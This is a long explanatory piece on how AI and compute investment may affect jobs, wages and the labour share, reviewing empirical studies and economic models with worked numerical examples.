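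These two results are compatible. People aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so they could lose a tenth of their jobs without much effect on a national measure.

### Do firms that adopt AI hire less?

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger followed about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to bring generative AI into the business. Six quarters after the technology started to spread, junior employment at adopters had fallen by nearly 8 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The junior decline came from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals.

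Firms that adopt AI are not a random group. A company that advertises for AI specialists may have other plans, such as moving from growth to cutting costs, that would reduce junior hiring anyway. Job adverts also miss companies whose staff start using a chatbot without the company hiring specialists.

A Danish study avoids the second problem by asking workers directly. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, at 7,000 workplaces, and matched their answers with official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than one or two percent. Workers who used language models saved about 3 percent of their working time.

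The Danish data end in 2024, and the American studies end in 2025. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so a finding of no effect in 2024 is weak evidence about 2026. The studies do show how to look for an effect. An effect on hiring appears first among people who don't yet have a job, so surveys of workers will miss it.

### Call centres

AI should affect customer service early, and Acemoglu and Restrepo worried that automation there would replace people without saving much money. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

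A fall of 5.3 percent in less than three years is about 2 percent a year. Call centres lose a far larger share of their staff each year to ordinary turnover, so they can shrink this fast just by not replacing everyone who leaves. That makes the change easy to miss, and much of the harm falls on people who would have taken those jobs.

The best direct evidence on whether people can find other work is what happens to those who leave their jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on ended up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. AI may be able to do those jobs too.

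The Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres, is an exception so far. Its industry association says contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. That category includes back-office work as well as call centres, so both reports can be accurate. Companies in rich countries may also be moving work to the Philippines while they automate some of it.

### Is new work appearing?

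In the past, most of the jobs that replaced lost ones were in new kinds of work and growing industries. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had already created new tasks for 8.4 percent of the workers they surveyed, including some who didn't use them. Teachers, for example, now spend time checking whether students wrote their own homework. But these are new tasks within existing jobs, and checking homework this way adds to teachers' work without teaching students more.

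The factories that make transformers and cooling units for data centres belong to durable manufacturing, where hours worked rose 0.9 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 0.2 percent for all nonfarm businesses. The sector also makes cars and aircraft, so AI may not be the reason. Durable manufacturing is too small to make up for weak hiring elsewhere, and hours across all manufacturing have fallen slightly since 2019.

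The census index that Autor and colleagues used to find new job titles, such as sommelier and fingernail technician, changes too slowly to show yet whether AI is creating new kinds of work. Anyone looking for such jobs now has to rely on job adverts, and employers may use a new title for old work.

If new kinds of work were spreading fast enough to absorb the people AI displaces, we would see higher pay before new job titles, because few people would have the skills at first and employers would have to compete for them. Employers are offering higher pay to some AI specialists, but not in the average job advert in late 2026.

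## Does more compute raise wages while people are still needed?

In late 2026, pay in American job adverts was rising slowly while companies spent more on compute than ever. Growth theory gives a reason to expect faster pay growth, because extra capital usually makes labour more valuable, as in Trammell and Patel's example of hammers and hands. The size of this effect depends on how easily machines could replace people.

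Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace labour with capital. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, define it as the percentage change in capital per worker divided by the percentage change in wages relative to the cost of capital. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent while the cost of machines stays the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use 5 percent more machines per worker, and the share of their spending that goes to workers rises. If it is 2, they use 20 percent more machines per worker, and workers' share falls. If it is 1, the shares don't change. Economists call capital and labour complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

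### Four times the capital

The usual formula is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights on capital (K) and labour (L), and σ for the elasticity, output is:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

It looks simpler for particular values. With an elasticity of 0.5 it becomes 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L), and with an elasticity of 2 it becomes (½√K + ½√L)². If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more unit of labour would add to output:

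wage = ½ × (Y ÷ L)^(1/σ)

In this example, labour stays at 1 while capital rises from 1 to 4. Before the increase, output is 1, the wage is 0.50 and the labour share is 50 percent, whatever the elasticity.

| With 4 units of capital | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Wage | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
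| Labour share | 80% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Return on each unit of capital | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Owners' total income | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Extra capital raises the wage unless machines and workers are perfect substitutes, in which case the wage doesn't change. But the better machines are at replacing people, the more output grows and the less of it workers get.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have four times as much capital but earn less in total, 0.32 instead of 0.50. Trammell and Patel explain this with a desert where a few people own all the oases. Anyone who digs another oasis earns more, but also pushes down the price of water. Each owner keeps digging because the lower price mostly hurts the others. Once everyone has dug, the desert is a swamp, and the owners together earn less than before.

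### Where the money goes when returns fall

Falling returns also affect where people invest. Suppose a unit of capital costs one unit of output and loses a tenth of its value each year, and investors want 5 percent on top of that. Each unit of capital then has to earn 0.15 units of output a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, the return drops to 0.15 when there are about 2.7 units of capital and the wage is about 1.05. Nobody would pay for a fourth unit, so investors with money left over would look for another industry, perhaps hotels or clinics, which would have to hire people. This is a large part of why reinvested profits could be good for workers whose own industry had finished growing.

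With an elasticity of 2, the return never falls below 0.25, however much capital there is. An investor who needs a return of 0.15 therefore never has to invest in anything else, so one kind of capital could absorb everybody's savings, leaving none for the hotels and clinics where people would have worked.

Wages can eventually rise higher when capital substitutes more easily for workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, the wage can't pass 2, because output can't pass 2 without more workers. With an elasticity of 2, the wage reaches 2 at 49 units of capital and keeps rising as capital grows. At 49 units, the labour share is only 12.5 percent.

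At the end of 2025, Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that a data centre could earn back its cost in about a year, so investors in compute had little reason to look elsewhere. Returns should fall as companies build more. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* treats AI as a third input beside workers and ordinary capital and assumes an elasticity of 2 between AI and labour. With 10 percent more AI capital, each unit of it earns about 4.7 percent less. The owners' total income from AI still rises by about 5 percent, so they would want to keep building for a long time.

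In the same model, that extra AI raises output by 1.4 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, and lowers the labour share by about 1 percent. The labour share falls whenever the elasticity between AI and labour is above 1, but the wage falls only if that elasticity is above about 3. The wage could never fall in the table above, which had only two inputs. It can fall in this model because people and AI systems both need a third input, ordinary capital such as buildings, vehicles and other equipment. If AI can easily do what people do, adding more of it is like adding workers who compete for the same equipment. The figures hold ordinary capital fixed, and some of the harm would go away if investors built more of it.

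### More machines, or more tasks for machines?

A company can buy more of the machines it already uses, or it can use machines for work that people used to do. *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) shows that when capital and labour are the only inputs, adding machines or improving them at tasks they already do always raises wages. Moving tasks from people to machines always lowers the labour share, whatever the elasticity of substitution, and can also lower wages.

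For example, in the simplest version of the model, where the elasticity is 1, suppose an economy has one worker and four machines, each exactly as good as the worker at any task it can do. Machines do half of the tasks. Then an invention lets them do 60 percent.

| | Before | Just after the invention | Return settles at 0.50 | Return settles at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
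| Output | 4.0 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Return on each machine | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Wage | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.83 | 1.91 |
| Labour share | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The invention raises output by 13 percent but cuts the worker's share of it from 50 to 40 percent, so the wage falls by 10 percent. The same four machines now have more tasks to cover, which makes each of them more valuable. That higher return gives owners a reason to buy more machines, which raises the wage. The wage returns to its original 2.00 at about 4.8 machines. If owners keep buying until the return falls to its original level, the wage ends up 41 percent higher than it started.

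The reinvested profits help the worker here by offsetting the harm from automation. They don't restore the labour share, which would take new tasks for people (what Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement).

The wage can fall with other numbers too. In an example with an elasticity of 0.7, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that more automation lowers wages if the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output. The US capital stock is worth about 3 years of output. Near the bottom of that range, machines are only slightly cheaper than people, so replacing people with them saves very little.

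The distinction also makes spending on compute hard to classify. A new data centre that runs last year's software for more customers is mostly extra capital. If a better model lets the same data centre do the work of an accounts department, that is automation, but the company's capital expenditure could be identical in both cases.

### What return will the owners settle for?

The last two columns of the table have the same technology and the same worker, but the wage is 2.83 in one and 1.91 in the other because owners stop buying machines at different points. Economists disagree about which case is more realistic.

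Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, take the optimistic side. They assume that the interest rate is constant in the long run, that firms compete, and that doubling every input doubles output. Total pay is then whatever remains of output after firms have paid for materials and capital. If a new technology increases output and capital costs the same as before, the gain has to go to workers. In the simplest case, with one good and one kind of worker:

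change in total pay = extra output from the technology − capital × rise in the interest rate

In an economy with several kinds of goods and workers, the average wage must rise as long as investment goods, such as machines, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Caselli and Manning point out that machines have been getting relatively cheaper. Memory chips became more expensive in 2026, but one year's prices matter little because Caselli and Manning's result compares economies that have finished adjusting.

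They also prove that at least one kind of worker must gain even when the price condition fails. If people can move freely between occupations, all workers gain, but free movement is a strong assumption for someone like a 55-year-old bookkeeper.

Caselli and Manning acknowledge that these results could fail if technology helps firms raise their mark-ups, or if labour is no longer the only input in fixed supply. If robots needed a rare earth, for example, its owners could collect the gains. With compute, the scarce input could be land with a power connection. The results also don't cover machines identical to people, because labour would then no longer be scarce.

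The interest rate is the assumption that Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, reject. Caselli and Manning saw no particular reason why new technology would raise it. Moll and his co-authors supply one. In their model, families build up fortunes and now and then lose them, so others always have to be saving to replace what disappears. Automation makes capital a bigger part of the economy, which means there is more to replace, and people will save that much only if they earn more on it. In the long run:

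return on wealth = discount rate + p × s × net capital share

The discount rate measures how impatient people are, p is the chance of losing a fortune in a given year, and s measures how reluctant people are to put off spending. If p is 4 percent and s is 2, automation that raises the net capital share (owners' share of income after replacing worn-out capital) from 20 to 30 percent permanently raises the return by 0.8 percentage points.

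Even a small rise in the interest rate matters because it applies to all the capital in the economy. By Caselli and Manning's formula, if an invention adds $10 billion to output in an economy with $200 billion of capital, a rise of five points would send the whole gain to the owners of capital, and a rise of 0.8 points would send them $1.6 billion of it. Higher interest rates also lead firms to build less, including shops and factories that would have hired people. So wages can stagnate, or even fall for the people whose jobs are easiest to automate, while the returns on wealth go up.

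Interest rates on government bonds fell for decades, but Moll and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict the theory, because it depends on the return investors earn on everything they own, including riskier assets such as businesses. They estimate that this return rose between 1980 and 2007, by 0.7 to 2 percentage points after adjusting for economic growth. When they simulate the automation of routine jobs since 1980, real wages fall at the bottom and in the middle, and the gap between top incomes and the rest widens about three-quarters as much as it actually did. However, they chose the amount of automation to match the whole fall in labour's share of income, so the simulation shows what automation could have done if it were the only cause of that fall.

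Moll and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for AI. A small industry can borrow without affecting the interest rates others pay, but data centres are no longer a small part of American business investment.

### Can a smaller share mean higher pay?

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that wages have risen partly because the labour share has fallen.

A higher labour share gives workers a bigger slice of output, but people also do more of the work by hand, so they may produce less per hour. The wage is highest at some labour share between 0 and 100 percent. Autor and Kausik prove that this share depends only on capital per worker.

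In the economy with one worker and four machines, the wage is highest when the labour share is about 58 percent. The share was already below that, at 50 percent, so further automation lowered the wage. With 12 machines, the wage is highest at a labour share of about 44 percent, and the same invention would have immediately raised the wage slightly. The wage-maximizing share is lower with more machines because a country with plentiful machines loses a lot by not using them.

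Using data for the United States and 11 other rich countries, Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share in all 12 was above the level that maximises wages. For the United States, they estimate that if the labour share falls by 1 percent (from 60 percent of output to 59.4 percent, say), the average wage rises by 2.4 percent. By this estimate, the falling labour share produced about 16 percent of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019. Most of the rest came from better technology and more capital per worker. In the other countries the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they think held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

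The theorem is sound, but the estimates are less certain because they assume competitive markets, with the labour share falling because of new technology or extra capital. If it falls because firms gain the power to charge more or pay less, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. As we saw, economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from this power.

The estimates also depend on the choice of units. In the formula behind them, the output gained from a lower labour share grows with the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars or euros. The American result implies a couple of hundred dollars of capital per hour. If Autor and Kausik had measured capital in thousands of dollars, the logarithm would have been negative, and the formula would have shown a falling labour share reducing wages, unless the productivity term changed to compensate. So the size of the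 output gain when a machine takes over a task is largely an assumption built into the formula. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, in their discussion of so-so technologies, that this gain can be large or tiny.

Autor and Kausik's argument is about average wages. They warn that automation could still cut pay in some sectors and increase inequality, because a small part of the population owns most of the capital.

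### What the estimates of the elasticity show

The elasticity determines whether extra capital raises the labour share, so economists have been estimating it since the 1960s. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. It put the long-run value for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and rejected a value of 1, which many economic models use for convenience.

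Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, some of which are probably the same ones. The average was 0.9, but the least precise studies tended to report the highest values, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish large, statistically significant results. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to better methods, such as comparing industries instead of countries, lowered it to 0.3, though the margin of error extends as high as 0.6.

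The best-known dissenter is Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that the rich get richer as they accumulate capital. His argument requires an elasticity above 1, because otherwise returns fall too fast for owners' share of income to keep growing. As Trammell and Patel describe his evidence, Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since, and capital's share of income was also lower. If capital and labour were complements, capital's share should have been higher.

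Trammell and Patel think other explanations are better, such as the heavy regulation of capital in both countries at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions once he left out housing and allowed for depreciation. Another argument against Piketty is that inventors mostly try to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarce input. And if capital could easily replace people, countries could keep growing just by saving more, and each new technology could permanently speed up growth. Instead, the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for a very long time.

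With an elasticity below 1, more capital should have raised the labour share, but the American labour share has fallen a lot since 2000. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation lowers the labour share and also makes capital more profitable, so companies buy more of it. The extra capital then reduces the fall rather than causing it. If they're right, Piketty's critics can be correct about the elasticity and workers can still end up with a smaller share of income.

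### Why past machines may be a poor guide

Nearly all of these estimates describe buildings, vehicles and factory equipment. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Aum and Shin, 2024) separated software from other equipment in data on Korean firms. Other equipment and labour were complements, with an elasticity of 0.6, but software and labour were substitutes, with an elasticity of 1.6. In the example where capital grows from 1 to 4, an elasticity of 0.6 gives a wage of 1.23 and a labour share of 72 percent, while an elasticity of 1.6 gives a wage of 0.82 and a labour share of 37 percent. The wage rises in both cases, but the owners do far better when the elasticity is 1.6.

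Aum and Shin attribute two-thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share between 1990 and 2018 to software. Half of that effect came from firms replacing people and half from higher mark-ups, which Caselli and Manning had said could stop their result from holding.

An AI server is equipment in a company's accounts, but customers use it much as they use software, which is a reason to expect an elasticity closer to 1.6 than to 0.6. Nobody has a reliable number for AI yet, and a preliminary paper with the same title, by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), explains why one is hard to get. Businesses mostly rent AI through the cloud, and part of what they pay doesn't count as capital in national statistics. A few companies that build the most advanced models dominate the figures. Other firms have to reorganise their work before AI is much use to them, so early data will understate how easily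 AI can eventually replace people.

A more basic problem is that one elasticity can't describe an economy where the list of automated tasks keeps growing. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a machine is a perfect substitute for a person in any task it can do. The economy as a whole can still have a low elasticity because the tasks depend on one another. A restaurant with a robot dishwasher, for example, still needs a cook. An elasticity of 0.5 describes the effect of buying more robot dishwashers, but not the effect of inventing a robot cook.

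*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a theory in which workers help to automate their own tasks, because AI systems learn from data that people create by doing their jobs. If tasks need one another, businesses must keep producing the ones that machines can't do yet, which creates the data to automate them. Strong complementarity therefore ends up removing the protection it gives wages when the list of tasks is fixed. Wages rise at first because machines get better at the tasks they already do, and later stop rising because people are left with fewer tasks. If the amount of capital is fixed, this happens slowly, and people keep a long tail of jobs that would cost more to do with compute.

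This is only a model, and it assumes that enough data will eventually make machines productive at any task. But if it is roughly right, rising wages over the next few years wouldn't be good evidence that people's remaining tasks are safe from automation.

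## What happens to wages once compute can do all the work?

Ricardo assumed that machinery needs people to operate it. That would no longer be true in an economy where compute and robots could do every task, including making more compute and robots.

### The loop without workers

In the simplest version of such an economy, output is proportional to the number of machines:

output = A × machines

A is what one machine produces in a year. Economists call this an AK economy, with K for capital. If owners reinvest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the number of machines grows at a constant rate:

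growth rate = s × A − δ

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume that each machine produces 0.5 units of output a year and that a tenth of the machines wear out each year. People in the model are patient enough to save 56 percent of output in the long run, so the economy grows 18 percent a year indefinitely (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18).

Growth slows in an economy that still needs workers, even if people save just as much. Suppose two economies each start with 100 machines and an output of 50. In one, output depends equally on machines and on a fixed number of workers (an elasticity of substitution of 1).

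| | Machines, workers scarce | Output, workers scarce | Machines, AK economy | Output, AK economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Year 10 | 291 | 85 | 523 | 262 |
| Year 20 | 459 | 107 | 2,739 | 1,370 |
| Limit | 784 | 140 | none | none |

When workers are scarce, each extra machine adds less output than the one before but wears out just as fast. At 784 machines, all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines, so the number of machines stops growing. Workers receive half of output, so their total pay rises with it, from 25 to 70. In the AK economy, where compute can do all the work, a worker who can do what one machine does earns 0.5 a year, however many machines there are.

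The loop produces growth only if people save a large share of output. If they saved 20 percent instead of 56, the growth rate would be 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1, which is zero.

Growth and the labour share have long been fairly steady in industrialised countries. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey models in which AI breaks one or both of these patterns, and the AK economy breaks both.

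### What is a worker worth in compute?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) extends the task model to an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute. Some work might still be too expensive to automate. He also assumes that compute grows without limit.

Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if output can't keep growing unless that work also expands or becomes immensely valuable. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and delivering goods. He calls the rest "supplementary" because output can keep growing without more of it. This might include hospitality, crafts, literature and perhaps academic economics.

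Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, the principle that two countries both gain when each specializes in the goods it gives up least to make, even if one is better at making everything. By that logic, compute should do the work where its advantage over people is greatest and leave the rest to them.

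A hypothetical clinic shows where the logic fails. Each visit takes one hour of paperwork and one hour of nursing. The clinic has 100 workers, who each have one hour to work and are equally good at both jobs. It takes one unit of compute for AI to do an hour of paperwork, and four for a robot to do an hour of nursing.

With no compute, the workers split their time and handle 50 visits. With 100 units of compute, the machines do all the paperwork and the people do all the nursing, as comparative advantage predicts, and the clinic handles 100 visits. With 600 units and the same division of work, the clinic would have 600 hours of paperwork but only 100 hours of nursing, so it would still handle 100 visits. If it instead uses five units for each extra visit, one for the paperwork and four for the nursing, the 500 extra units provide 100 more visits, and robots do half of the nursing.

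Comparative advantage still explains why all the people are nurses, but it doesn't keep machines out of nursing, because the amount of compute can grow while the number of nurses is fixed.

An extra nurse would save the clinic four units of compute, enough for 0.8 of a visit, so the nurse's wage is 0.8 of a visit. It stays there however much compute the clinic buys. That is more than the 0.5 visits each worker produced without compute, but if robots improved until an hour of nursing took only one unit, the wage would fall back to 0.5.

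Restrepo proves that any economy ends up like the clinic if all its work is bottleneck work:

output = A × (compute + human compute)

Here A is the output from one unit of compute, and human compute is the amount of compute it would take to do everything that people do. Each person earns the compute-equivalent wage, which is A times the compute needed to replace them. Suppose A is 2 and there are 100 workers, each worth one unit of compute:

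| Compute | Output | Total wages | Income of compute owners | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 900 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 20,000 | 200 | 19,800 | 1% |

Wages don't fall in this example. They stop growing, and nearly all the growth goes to whoever owns the compute.

People who do supplementary work earn less than their compute-equivalent wage, because automating their work would be profitable if they earned more. Restrepo treats the human touch the same way, as something a machine can make up for with enough extra compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that extra compute can't make up for it in athletes, because people watch sport to see other people struggle and win.

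Wages can keep rising if AI also does scientific research. In Restrepo's extended model, compute improves technology, which makes both compute and people more productive. If compute grows by 20 percent a year and each extra 1 percent of compute improves technology by 0.5 percent, wages eventually grow by 10 percent a year and output by 30 percent. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, even as wages rise quickly.

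### A gradual transition or a sudden one

Wages could take very different paths to this end point. For example, an accountant might enter invoices, prepare tax returns and advise clients, with each task taking more compute than the one before.

If AI can already do all three tasks but compute is scarce, companies automate a task only when it's worth the compute. They automate invoices first. The accountant's pay slips for a while as accountants move to the other two tasks, but can then recover. Eventually it reaches the cost of the compute needed to advise clients and follows that cost from then on. Restrepo shows that total wages rise throughout this kind of transition.

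If compute is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, firms automate each task as soon as AI learns to do it. Wages can jump up or down along the way. For example, when AI learns to advise clients, an accountant's pay drops suddenly because it had included a premium for a skill that nobody could automate.

Thompson and colleagues expect that some tasks will be automated only when AI improves, and others only when compute gets cheaper. The chip shortages and late deliveries of 2026 suggest that a lack of compute is holding back at least some automation.

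Korinek and Suh consider what happens when a large group of tasks suddenly becomes possible to automate before anyone has built the compute to do them. They suggest that the rapid rise of language models may be an example. Compute then earns more than any other kind of capital, so all new investment goes into it. While compute is replacing people in those tasks, each new data centre lowers wages. Once machines have taken over the whole group, further investment in compute raises wages, and the return on compute falls to match that of other capital. On this account, wages could be falling during the years when companies invest the most.

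In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall during a gradual transition because people need only compute to work with. In Korinek and Suh's model, people and compute also compete for ordinary capital.

### The race between saving and automation

Restrepo assumes that compute grows. Nobody in his model saves money or builds a data centre, so it has no reinvestment. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model where the compute comes from. In Korinek and Suh's model, people use their savings to build machines, and wages depend on whether saving keeps up with automation.

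Machines and people are equally good at any automated task in this model, and people do everything else. Workers earn more than machines only as long as:

machines per worker > automated tasks ÷ remaining tasks

If machines can do 80 percent of tasks, workers earn more than a machine only when there are more than four machines for each worker. At 95 percent, there have to be more than 19. With fewer than that, some people have to go back to tasks that machines can do, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

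This gives reinvested profits a clear job. They have to multiply the machines fast enough to keep workers scarce. With Korinek and Suh's numbers and a constant saving rate of 56 percent, long-run growth depends on how quickly the remaining tasks disappear:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Wage growth | Output growth | Labour share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
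| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% | 0% |
| 20% | 0%, after a fall | 18% | 0% |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a point, in this case 9 percent a year. Beyond that, owners can't build machines quickly enough to keep up.

The table assumes that some tasks always remain for people. If machines can eventually do everything, no rate of saving can protect the wage. In a simulation where this takes 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. Where it takes five years, they collapse after about three, falling 64 percent, from about 1.40 to 0.50. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long list of harder ones. Wages also collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once people have built enough machines.

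Korinek and Suh also work out what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year case, it would step in after 14 years, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would give up little output at first, but eventually almost all of what it could have produced.

### Could total wages fall?

Restrepo also proves that AGI can't make workers as a group worse off than they were before they had any compute. Suppose 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. If they produced more there than they earned outside, the move would raise total output. But in a competitive economy, firms already use everyone where they add most, so the move can't raise output. Wages outside must therefore be at least as high as what people could produce in the zone.

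The proof is correct, but it sets a low floor. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, whereas workers today already use many machines. At the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a worker with 4.6 machines produces 2.14 and earns 1.40. After full automation, the worker earns 0.50, exactly what someone in that model can produce with no machines. To restore the old wage, the zone would need 4.6 machines for each worker. Each machine would then rent for 0.50, so they would cost 2.30 in total, more than the 2.14 the worker produces.

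Thompson and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. They accept that workers gain when an economy moves from no automation to full automation, but doubt that workers would gain if it started from today's partial automation.

The proof also fails if people need something scarce that machines also use, as Restrepo acknowledges. Suppose 100 farmers work 100 acres, grow 1,000 sacks of grain and split them equally with the landlords, so each farmer earns 5 sacks and each acre rents for 5. If robot farms and solar panels push the rent to 10 sacks an acre, the farmers can afford only 25 acres. They grow 500 sacks, pay half in rent and earn 2.5 sacks each.

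If each farmer had owned an acre, the farmers would have gained, with 2.5 sacks from work and 10 in rent. Restrepo similarly argues in his defence that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That reassures only people who own some of those resources. He also expects AGI to expand the supply of some of them, such as energy.

Korinek and Suh reach a more pessimistic result by adding a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of all income. Even if machines never run out of new tasks to learn, wages in their model peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. Both then earn only the minimum that savers will accept for owning a machine, which is 0.14 with their numbers instead of 0.50.

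### Weak links

Wages could turn out differently if there is a task that only people can do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Their model can have steady growth and a constant capital share well below 100 percent even when nearly everything is automated.

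Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the work:

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The gain in output from making some work infinitely productive depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 percent or less if σ is 0.5 or lower. Making half of everything that workers are paid for infinitely productive, about a third of the economy, would raise output by 18 percent if σ is 0.3 and more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

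The long-run outcome for workers depends on whether, and how quickly, machines take over the last few tasks. If people always have to do 5 percent of all tasks, automating the rest would multiply output by about 3.6, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks, and labour's share of income would approach 100 percent. If machines can do everything, capital's share reaches 100 percent. If machines take over the last tasks ever more slowly, capital's share can settle at about 36 percent.

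When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. So steady growth today is not evidence for any one of the three cases over the others.

They also try assuming that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then reaches almost 10 percent a year by 2040, and unless people have to do some essential tasks for ever, income becomes infinite before 2060. (An infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped describing a real economy.)

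Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously people take weak links. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040, but predicts at least 30 percent, expecting automation to come sooner than they assume.

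Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that, for American business as a whole, machines improve faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that estimate falls to nearly zero. Their data also come from machines that, unlike AI, could each do only a few things.

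Some candidates for a lasting weak link are kinds of judgement. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which one to invert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points to the cost of having people check what AI has done. Either task could support high wages for the people who do it, but AI developers want to automate both.

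### Robots, chips and power

Physical work may take longer to automate. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that walking and grasping are much harder for computers than the reasoning that people find difficult. Building on this, Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, estimates that a language model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second for reasoning tasks, and a robot needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ to handle objects.

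Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second. Replacing 4 billion workers would take four times that capacity if they all did office work requiring 10¹³ operations a second each, and 40,000 times that capacity if they all did physical work requiring 10¹⁷.

In Bara's numerical example, half of income goes to cognitive work and half to physical work. Machines can do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92, so the labour share falls from 100 to 50 percent and stays there for 80 years before reaching zero. The example assumes a tiny workforce and compute growth of about 22 percent a year, so the dates are only illustrative. If compute doubled every year, machines would reach the same two points after about 3 and 27 years.

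Bara also proves that the labour share never reaches zero if machines can never do some essential physical task, or if compute stops growing. Human bodies can do such tasks, so it is hard to believe that machines never will, but a long delay is much more plausible. Such a delay would also slow the reinvestment loop, because building data centres is physical work.

Cost could stop compute from growing. Thompson and colleagues note that the performance of ordinary processors improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. The parallel chips that AI uses kept improving for longer, but they face the same limits as their parts approach the size of atoms. Better algorithms can make up for the slowdown for a time. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient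 chips were equivalent to a 45-fold increase.

If both kinds of progress slowed, more compute would cost proportionally more, and people could stay cheaper than machines at many tasks. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which found that employing people would remain cheaper in some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. In the example where A is 2, if compute stopped growing at 900 units, the labour share would stay at 10 percent.

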